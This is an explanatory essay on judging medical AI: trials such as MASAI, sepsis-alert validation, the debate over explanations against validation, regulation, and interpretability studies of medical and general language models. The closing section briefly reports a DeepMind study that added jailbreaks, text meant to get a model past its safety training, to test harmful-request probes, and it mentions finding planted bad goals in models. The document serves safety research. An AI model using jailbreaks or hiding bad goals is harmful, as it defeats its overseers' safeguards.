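Transpara's marks are closer to a second output than to the explanations they resemble. Each mark gives a location and a degree of suspicion, but no reason for either. Transpara's developers trained it to find and score suspicious regions, using images in which more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers had been marked. Arun and colleagues recommended this kind of network for locating disease.

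MASAI cannot show how much the marks helped, because the AI group also had risk scores, a different number of readers and an instruction to recall the riskiest cases. To measure the effect of the marks, the researchers would have needed a third group whose radiologists saw the scores but not the marks.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, radiologists did not see the AI's results during their first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images above a set risk score went to a joint meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had been suspicious. Hernström and colleagues report that detection rose by 4% to 5% in two studies that added AI to human reading, one from Sweden and one from Hungary, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that radiologists' access to the scores and marks may explain some of the difference, but the studies also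 used different software.

In the trial, radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias. But a low score might also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer, which the false-positive rate would not show. The final count of interval cancers is better evidence on that risk, and it shows no sign of a large harm.

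The designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They aimed "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare in cases with low scores and common in cases with high scores should raise fewer false alarms on the low scores and look harder at the high ones. This can work without any explanation, as long as the scores are accurate. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

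The results come from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Other programmes are now testing AI more widely. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years.

Doctors can also use AI scores to decide who gets a further test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, doctors offered MRI scans to women with negative mammograms but high AI scores. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was over five times lower among those who had the scan. The MRI provides separate evidence of whether there is a tumour, so nobody has to judge the AI's reasons.

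### External validation

External validation, or testing on outside data, catches models that depend on local patients, equipment or habits. It revealed the poor performance of Epic's sepsis alert and several shortcuts in imaging models. But it is unreliable when the labels used for testing are poor. Epic's own tests covered three sites, but if the definition of sepsis is poor, testing at more sites with the same definition repeats the error.

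Wong and colleagues used a stricter clinical definition of sepsis, but it still counts only patients who had a culture and received antibiotics. A septic patient whom everyone overlooked would therefore count as healthy, so the study would score an alert for that patient as false and no alert as correct.

Tests on stored cases also don't reproduce the conditions in which clinicians work. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 vignette studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, pooled sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, but there were concerns about bias in half the studies. In several studies about half the scans showed cancer, whereas screening in MASAI found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Clinicians who expect cancer in half the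 scans may respond differently to an AI's alarm from those who rarely see cancer.

### Subgroup testing

Testing a model separately on each group of patients can reveal failures that a good average hides, such as those in patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain. Wong and colleagues checked the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences apart from those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. In MASAI, sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

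The test can cover only groups recorded in the data. MASAI did not collect race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the AI worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. MetroHealth had 1,850 patients with sepsis, of whom 30 were Asian. If a model caught 18 of those 30, its true sensitivity for Asian patients could plausibly lie between about 42% and 75%.

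### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in patients, equipment, medical practice or the software itself that moves a model's performance away from what earlier tests found. Staff can detect some drift before diagnoses are known by counting how often the model gives each score. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give the top score to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it. Staff can't tell from such a count alone whether the cause is a fault or a harmless difference between populations, but they can have the count within weeks, and a discrepancy gives them a reason to investigate.

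Monitoring performance takes longer, and the result depends on which cancers are counted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara's version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the flagging of cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not of those they missed. A programme that tracked only screen-detected cancers would have overestimated the update's value, and data on interval cancers take about two years to collect.

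An alert can also change the data used to judge it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them, the patient may then count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found no increase in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived. A correct alert can also look like a false alarm if the early treatment it prompts stops an infection before it damages any organ.

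### Uncertainty estimates

Some software estimates how far a user can rely on each output and leaves the doubtful cases to a person. If the software settles a share c of the cases, then:

overall error rate = c × (AI's error rate on the cases it settles) + (1 − c) × (people's error rate on the rest)

Suppose an AI decides 800 of 1,000 cases with a 1% error rate and leaves the other 200, which are harder, to a radiologist who gets 10% of them wrong. Together they make 8 + 20 = 28 errors. If the AI would get 20% of the hard cases wrong, letting it decide every case would result in 8 + 40 = 48 errors.

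*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a version for mammograms that Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Harvard, presented in December 2026. The software sorts its outputs into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it suggests that radiologists use their own judgement. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the sorted outputs (93% elsewhere in the article). Specificity did not differ significantly.

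The test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening population would, because about a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared turned out to show cancer. Bahl said that larger studies are needed. But the approach addresses whether to rely on the AI for a particular patient, which heatmaps do not.

The danger is that a model can be confident and wrong. A model that detects pneumonia from a metal marker may be most certain when the marker is clearest, and its wrong answers would then be treated as reliable. A model may also be confident about patients unlike those it was trained on. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà concluded in 2020 that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify such patients from medical records.

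Sorting by risk has a similar drawback. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only those the AI rated as high-risk. This could cut their reading by about 70%, but it would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Explanations would not help, because nobody would open those images.

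### The argument for validation over explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that medicine should put its effort into validation. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. People ask for explanations because they want AI that deserves trust, works safely and treats groups of patients fairly.
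2. Current methods give only a partial account of why a model produced an output. A heatmap shows where the model responded, and the reader has to guess what it responded to.
3. Readers tend to guess that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.
4. Explanations can also be wrong, and they come with no guarantee of how often they are right.
5. A clinician therefore cannot use an explanation to decide whether one patient's output is correct.
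6. Testing a model on enough varied patients measures its safety and fairness directly.
7. Regulators and hospitals should therefore insist on thorough internal and external validation and should not make explanations a requirement.

They still think explanations are useful for examining a model's overall behaviour, for instance when developers look for faults. Like Babic and colleagues, they compare medical AI with drugs that doctors trust because of trials.

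Experiments since 2021 support the middle steps of this argument. In the JAMA study, for example, heatmaps that highlighted the wrong bones did not reliably stop clinicians from following a biased model. The fifth step does not always hold for readable models or for patient records, where an explanation names a variable that the doctor can check.

Validation alone also can't do everything claimed for it in the sixth step. A sensitivity of 80% describes a group, but a doctor who knows it still has to decide about one patient. And the argument assumes that someone will do the testing, while Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally.

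### Replies to the argument

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to this and similar criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that explanations cannot replace validation but argue that no one has to choose between the two. They write that thorough evaluation should be the default and that "it often is, given current regulations". The evidence is against the second claim, since Abulibdeh and colleagues found that hardly any AI devices had a trial that measured patients' outcomes.

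Cinà and colleagues' stronger point is that no trial covers every future site. The sepsis alert's AUC, for example, ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals. Trials also often include unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date. The researchers want clinicians to use explanations to notice failures that validation missed. If an explanation indicates that the AI treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result alarming, the doctor can disregard the output and report it.

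This is plausible for patient records, because each variable has a clear meaning. Cinà and colleagues concede that it works less well for images, where nobody can be sure the model recognised the same thing as the doctor. Studies of clinicians give little reason to rely on it as the main safeguard. A hospital can instead test a model it adopts on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend, and treat any reports from doctors as additional warnings.

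The two sides largely agree that explanations can help developers. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations let developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial, and can suggest which patient characteristics the trial should balance between its groups. Ghassemi and colleagues allow for this kind of use. For example, a developer could have questioned the sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders early and at little cost.

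Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only trained staff may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to know how it can fail. But users can learn this from test results as well as from an explanation of how the machine works. The most useful fact about the sepsis alert, that it missed two patients in three, came from testing.

A different reply is that patients may be owed reasons, whether or not reasons make the AI more accurate. A woman facing a biopsy can fairly ask why she needs one, and citing the screening programme's specificity would not answer her question. Accuracy figures can't settle whether she is owed an answer, because that is a matter of respect and consent. But an explanation that doesn't reflect how the decision was made hardly gives her what she is owed, so this argument supports faithful explanations, not merely plausible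 ones.

In many cases the clinician can give a medical reason instead of an explanation of the model. Hernström and colleagues show a mammogram on which the AI marked a small mass with spiky edges. The radiologist recalled the woman, who turned out to have a 5-millimetre invasive cancer. The doctor could tell her about the mass without knowing how the network had scored it. A sepsis score gives the clinician less to point to, so a patient whose treatment depended mainly on one would have a stronger claim to an explanation of the model itself.

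### What US and EU rules ask for

US law has no general requirement that an AI medical device explain its outputs. Explanations matter mostly for decision-support software, which can be exempt from FDA review if professionals can independently check its advice. FDA guidance recommends that makers describe the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so adding a heatmap would not exempt a mammography product.

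The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring, in Article 13, that high-risk systems be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. When and how far these duties apply to such devices depends on amendments that the European Commission proposed in late 2025.

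Patients have a narrower right under Article 86, which entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only listed uses, which include emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices. The EU's data protection law also gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That right covers decisions made without real human involvement, so it rarely applies to a diagnosis that a doctor has made with an AI's help.

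These provisions don't require makers to show that their explanations are faithful or that they improve decisions. Cinà and colleagues think explanation methods are too immature for strict requirements, and suggest that regulators let makers choose a method but ask them to justify the choice. A stricter rule would require makers to test clinicians with and without the explanations, on cases that include the AI's mistakes.

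## Looking inside medical models

Testing a model on patients can show that it fails at a particular hospital, but not which part of the model causes the failure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that part by changing a component inside the network and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

A heatmap highlights a region of the image rather than a component of the network, and drawing one doesn't test whether that region affects the model's answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined several medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It altered parts of chest X-rays to find out which ones affected the models' answers. The models' attention heatmaps overlapped the relevant regions no more than random controls did. In MedGemma, a medical model from Google, areas that received more attention tended to matter less to the answer.

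Some mechanistic studies of medical models only describe a component by listing what activates it. Others confirm a component's causal role by changing it and observing a change in the output. A few use the component to repair a fault, and the hardest test of a repair is whether it helps at a new site. These are all laboratory studies of stored images or text.

### Sparse autoencoders

At any layer, a network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network uses each one for several purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a few active features from a large set.

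Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, trained an autoencoder on a network that processes microscope images of prostate tissue. The network represents each image patch as 768 numbers, which the autoencoder converts into 3,840 features.

1. Encode: h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ). Here z is the network's activity and h lists the strength of every feature. Wₑ, bₑ and b_d are settings learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
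2. Decode: ẑ = W_d h + b_d. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of W_d. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the activity.
3. Train: minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily to penalise them. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

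Suppose z has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: "tube" with direction (1, 0), "rib" with (0, 1) and "printed text" with (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild z exactly from 3 units of "tube" and 4 of "rib", or from 5 units of "printed text" alone. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller with "printed text".

The training therefore rewards a short description of the activity, even if later layers don't use the activity in that form, or at all.

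Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activity that 909,873 CT and MRI images produced in two image networks. For comparison, they used a network with random weights. The best autoencoder for the random network reproduced 92% of the variation in its activity, compared with 94% for a biomedical network. But the random network's features were poor at recognising anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65.

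Wesp and colleagues then had a vision-language model describe what each feature responded to. Given five descriptions, a second copy of the model picked the right one for 83 of 100 features from one trained network and 70 of 100 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. These were the 100 features that responded most consistently to particular organs, so a typical feature is probably harder to describe. The scans showed normal anatomy, and the researchers did not test what happens when a feature changes, so the study provides no evidence yet about diagnosis.

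Other autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k strongest features for each input. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction in GPT-2, an old language model, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a rewording fell from about 65% to 50%. Features just above the cutoff easily lose their place to others, so an auditor who relied on one could miss a problem because someone had phrased a note differently.

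### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by switching it off, which they call ablation. They subtract the feature's contribution from the activity z and let the rest of the network run on the result, z′ = z − hᵢdᵢ, where hᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. If the diagnosis changes, the network was using something in that direction. Researchers can also ablate other components by setting each one's output to zero or to its average value.

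Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an X-ray with printed text and a copy with the text painted out. The researcher runs the network on both, then repeats the run on the original X-ray with one component's activity replaced by its activity from the painted-out run. If the output moves towards the output for the painted-out copy, some of the text's influence passes through that component.

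These tests are necessary because a feature can track a behaviour closely without influencing it much. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a general-purpose language model completing a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

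A null result is harder to interpret. If ablation changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may carry the same information.

### Text in the corner of an X-ray

A 2026 study of chest X-rays depends on this ambiguity. The study is about attention heads, the components of a transformer that compute its attention weights.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a standard vision transformer, using 200 films from a public COVID-19 collection. On the first film they examined, one head gave 35% of its attention to a single patch out of 196, in a corner with stamped text. Evenly spread attention would have given that patch 0.5%.

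They classed 123 of the 200 films (62%) as affected, meaning that the head's average attention in the top left corner was more than twice that in the centre. They then used software to paint over the corner with texture resembling the surrounding image. The head's attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its previous level on average in the affected films, but did not rise in the other 77. This is good evidence that the text influenced where the head attended.

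Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether the head influenced diagnoses by removing it from a publicly available classifier of the same design, which other developers had trained on chest X-rays. They then removed it together with two other heads.

| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, affected films | Diagnoses changed, other films | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

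Removing these three heads did not change more diagnoses on the affected films, as it should have if the classifier had been getting information from the text through them. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the shortcut redundantly, so other heads supply the information when these are missing. They argue that developers should audit a model's components because ordinary tests of its output cannot detect such a shortcut.

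A simpler explanation is that the classifier's diagnoses do not depend on the text. The painting experiment measured the head's attention but not the diagnosis, so it showed that text affects the head but did not show that either affects the diagnosis.

The head's origin also supports the simpler explanation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs. That network had never learned to diagnose anything, so the head's attention to the corner cannot have begun as a shortcut for detecting disease. The affected films had higher contrast in the corner, and a head that responds to small, high-contrast details could be useful for photographs of any kind.

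Retraining the network on X-rays left the habit almost unchanged, with the share of affected films going from 61.5% to 62.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that the training reinforced the head because the text helped predict the diagnosis. But the share would also stay the same if the text made no difference to the diagnosis, since training would then do little to change the head.

The three-head test is a weak test of redundancy. The two additional heads were among the most focused in the network, but neither gave more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch, about as much as many unfocused heads did. The study reports no measurements showing that they read the corner. The groups are also so small that, by a rough calculation, the true rate of changed diagnoses on affected films could be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than on the others.

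Redundant storage remains possible, but the argument for it assumes that this classifier uses the printed text. Other COVID-19 classifiers did rely on such text, but nobody has tested whether this one does. A researcher could paint out the text, or swap it between films of ill and healthy patients, and check whether the diagnosis changes. Painting over an equally large patch elsewhere would show how much the editing itself affects the diagnosis. If only the text edits changed diagnoses, the classifier would depend on the text.

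Patching could then show which heads carry the information. The researcher would copy the activity of the three heads from the painted-out film into the run on the original, then repeat this with more and more heads. If patching three heads had little effect but patching 20 reversed the diagnosis, that would be evidence of redundancy. The researcher should also include a classifier trained on films where the text predicts the disease, to make sure there is a shortcut to find.

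Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a related experiment, retraining the network separately on two matched sets of X-rays, one with consistent text and one without any. This would show whether training creates the dependence on text, provided they also tested both networks on X-rays with swapped text.

In another medical model, switching off text-reading heads clearly changed the answers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added misleading labels to skin photographs, such as the word for a harmless lesion on a picture of a melanoma. This lowered a skin-lesion model's accuracy by up to 22 points. They ranked the model's attention heads by how much each attended to text and switched them off in that order. They kept a head off only if this helped on the labeled images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1 point.

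Accuracy on images with the planted text recovered by up to 19 points, and accuracy on images without it rose in three of four collections. The researchers knew that the text was changing the answers before they removed anything, a step missing from the X-ray study. But they had planted the text themselves, so the repair protects against tampering and may not help with the marks that hospitals put on their images.

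### Race in clinical language models

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features related to race in two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and searched for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race.

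The features' existing labels were of limited use because they fitted general text better than clinical notes. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to mentions of heart valve replacements in the notes. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from clinical examples.

The feature that best predicted race responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients. It also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. The researchers artificially strengthened this feature, a method called steering, and asked each model whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it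 by 9 in the larger.

None of the models' written reasons mentioned race as a factor, so in this case the intervention revealed an influence that those reasons left out. But the size of the effect is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to adjust the feature partly by how many "yes" answers resulted, while keeping the text fluent.

Switching off the feature worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

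On more realistic tasks, the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of a condition or the need for pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace compared the answers for the same case with the patient described as Black or as white, and found a significant difference in all five tests. When they switched off all the race features they had found, the difference didn't change in three tests and shrank slightly in two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four tests, though it overcorrected in the cocaine test. Switching off the features may have had little effect because information about race is mixed up with medical concepts in real notes. If so, removing all of it would also remove information the model needs.

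Information that can be read inside a model cannot always be used to correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested language models on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The models' internal activity distinguished dangerous cases almost perfectly, over 50 points better than their answers did. Four methods of intervening on that activity did little to close the gap. Only one corrected more errors than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed cases. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) reports more success with errors caused by false cues in clinical text, which steering reduced but did not eliminate.

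### Repairing a model that detects chest drains

Researchers can also use what they find inside a model when training it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tests this on detecting collapsed lungs. In its training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

After a language model had picked out the sparse autoencoder features that looked like false cues, the researchers used those features to sort X-rays into likely drain and no-drain groups. The difference in internal activity between the groups gave them the directions that represented the cue. They then trained the final layer of the classifier with an extra penalty:

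loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (change in output along those directions)²

The penalty leaves the information about the drain in the network but discourages the classifier from using it.

The researchers split patients into four groups, by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain, and reported accuracy for the group where the model did worst. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on equal numbers from each group. The best versions of the penalty matched or slightly exceeded 56.0%.

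This repaired a planted shortcut, but 56% is only slightly better than chance. Each test group had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's score by 4 percentage points. The method also relied on drain labels more than its automation suggests. The language model didn't see them, but the researchers had used them to balance the 600 X-rays it helped sort and to choose the training settings.

The researchers froze the network that supplied the internal activity, so it could not adapt to the penalty. When they trained a whole network to identify birds, penalising one fixed direction led the network to store information about the background along a different one. A developer who repairs a full model this way would have to keep checking which direction encodes the cue.

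### When rewording a question changes the answer

A vision-language model may give different answers when the same question is worded differently, such as "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" and "Is there evidence of a pneumothorax?" For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of them. Between 3% and 37% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the set of images.

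To find out why rewording a question could reverse MedGemma-4B's answer, the researchers used an existing sparse autoencoder for the Gemma family. In 158 cases where the answer had reversed, they compared the features active for each wording. One of the features that changed most, number 3818 in layer 17, responded to formal language. When the question was about an enlarged heart, the feature's strength was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The word "evidence" alone did not explain this, since the feature was strong for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and weak for "Any evidence of X here?"

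To test its causal role, Sadanandan and Behzadan patched the feature back to its strength under the original wording:

patched activity = activity for the rewording − (change in the feature's strength × its direction)

They then measured the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, patching undid 45% of the rewording's effect on the margin, but it changed the answer back in only 23 of the 158 cases (15%). For example, if a rewording moves the margin from +1 to −2, undoing 45% of that change brings it to −0.65, and the answer is still "no". Patching had almost no effect in cases where the rewording had not changed the answer.

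Sadanandan and Behzadan believe that formal wording makes the model less likely to answer "yes". This fits most of their examples, but in one the model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" (partial collapse of a lung) and "yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" The evidence that the feature affects answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for their explanation of how it does so.

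Next, they switched the feature off for every question about X-rays from a Boston hospital. As an alternative that requires no knowledge of the model's internals, they rewrote every question in the standard form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

| Change | Questions where a rewording changed the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
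| Standard question | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength had almost no effect, so the improvement in consistency was specific to feature 3818. Across the 4,407 test questions, switching off feature 3818 made the answers consistent for about 210 more questions, but it also added about 57 wrong answers. Whether a hospital should accept that trade depends on which answers became wrong, but the study did not measure changes in false positives or false negatives.

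Consistency can also be a sign that a model is ignoring the image. A larger version of MedGemma changed its answers less often than the 4B version, but it gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image. Switching off feature 3818 did not have this drawback, since the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image fell slightly, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

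### How far the results have gone

The last column of the table covers images from a hospital, scanner or preparation method whose data was not used to find or fix the component.

| Component | Described | Causally confirmed | Repaired | Helped at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy features in CT and MRI networks | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Corner-reading head in X-ray networks | Yes | Text affects the head, but no effect on diagnosis shown | No | No |
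| Text-reading heads in a skin-lesion model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for planted text | Not shown |
| Race features in clinical language models | Yes | Yes, by steering | In invented patients, barely in real notes | Not tested |
| Drain features in an X-ray network | Yes | Yes, for a planted shortcut | Yes, to a low level of accuracy | Not tested |
| Formal-wording feature in MedGemma-4B | Yes | Yes | More consistent, less accurate | Same trade-off at a second hospital |
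| Scanner features in a tissue network | Yes | Partly | Slight gain | Slight average gain at the same hospital |

The scanner result comes from Witte and colleagues, who wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years. They scanned the same tissue samples in two ways, found the features that best distinguished the two sets of scans, and removed those features before training the predictor. They then tested it on tissue prepared and scanned in four other ways, all at one hospital in Hamburg.

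Without the autoencoder, the average AUC under the four new conditions was 0.614. Removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average to 0.622, although AUC dropped in one of the four. Removing 256 features worked best for the two original kinds of scan, but it gave an average of 0.610 under the new conditions, slightly worse than without the autoencoder. A developer with no images from the new conditions would probably have removed 256 features and missed the improvement.

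Sadanandan and Behzadan tested their intervention on X-rays from a hospital in Spain. Switching off the wording feature reduced the share of questions with changed answers from 42.4% to 33.8%, but accuracy fell again, this time by 1.5 points. Even with the intervention, the model was about twice as inconsistent on the Spanish X-rays as it had been on the Boston X-rays without the intervention.

Retraining a small part of the model worked better. After adjustments to layers 15 to 19, the model answered 82.1% of the Spanish questions correctly, up from 59.0%, and the share of rewordings that changed its answer fell from 13.1% to 7.5%. The wording feature is most active in those layers, so finding such features might help developers decide which part of a model to retrain.

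## What has been measured in deployed general-purpose models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic build general-purpose language models and employ researchers to study what happens inside them. Since 2025, these researchers have increasingly judged their tools by whether the tools help with a practical task, such as detecting a harmful request, and whether a simpler method would work as well. Most of the results come from laboratory experiments, but some concern models that the public uses.

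### Sparse autoencoders on a detection task

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers cannot check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right ones. In a 2025 laboratory study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind instead tested whether autoencoders could help with a task that has a measurable result, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small and now old model.

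They compared the autoencoders with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect some property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activity, and training on labeled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe built on an autoencoder works the same way but uses the strengths of only one or a few features. The researchers expected that with so few inputs, the probe would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts and so would work better on unfamiliar ones.

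The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model past its safety training. They also made some harmful prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training set.

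| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activity | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Close to perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the full activity | 0.04 to 0.05 below the full activity |

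The restriction therefore made results worse where the researchers had expected it to improve them. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the reason, as the last row shows, is that the autoencoder discards some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests. "Harmful intent" may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly on this task.

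The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions while the harmless ones included questions. This was a shortcut, like the metal markers on X-rays. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison. Doing so also helped the linear probe, so the table may understate the autoencoders' value.

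But a simpler method might have found the question marks too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found false cues and poor data as successfully as the autoencoders had, using methods without an autoencoder, such as looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. They also tested autoencoder probes under difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how an autoencoder repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong enough method to compare it with.

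Smith and colleagues mention an exception, an Anthropic study in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage at detecting requests to misuse biology. They also warn against reading too much into any single failure, since the task may suit autoencoders badly. They were concerned that so few tasks had been found where autoencoders clearly did better. They gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, but kept the tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

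### Checks with a known answer

No list of true features exists for real networks, but researchers can make artificial data whose features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on such data, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features. Real networks may be easier or harder than the artificial data, so the figure does not carry over directly. The result does show that an autoencoder can complete its training and still miss most of the features it was meant to find.

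Another check is to compare an autoencoder with a random baseline, in which random numbers replace values that training would normally set. If the random version scores as well, the score is not evidence that the features are meaningful. In Wesp and colleagues' study of CT and MRI images, the random baseline scored as well as the autoencoder on reconstruction but worse on recognising anatomy.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that, for language models, better reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A developer who chose among autoencoders by reconstruction error could therefore pick one that does worse on those tasks.

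### DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change by the DeepMind team, which includes Neel Nanda. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems. It would choose problems that suited its skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems that researchers cannot yet measure. For example, finding a bad goal that colleagues have planted in a model is a proxy for finding one that arose by accident. The team was also willing to use methods that don't involve a network's internals, and it urged other researchers to take the same approach.

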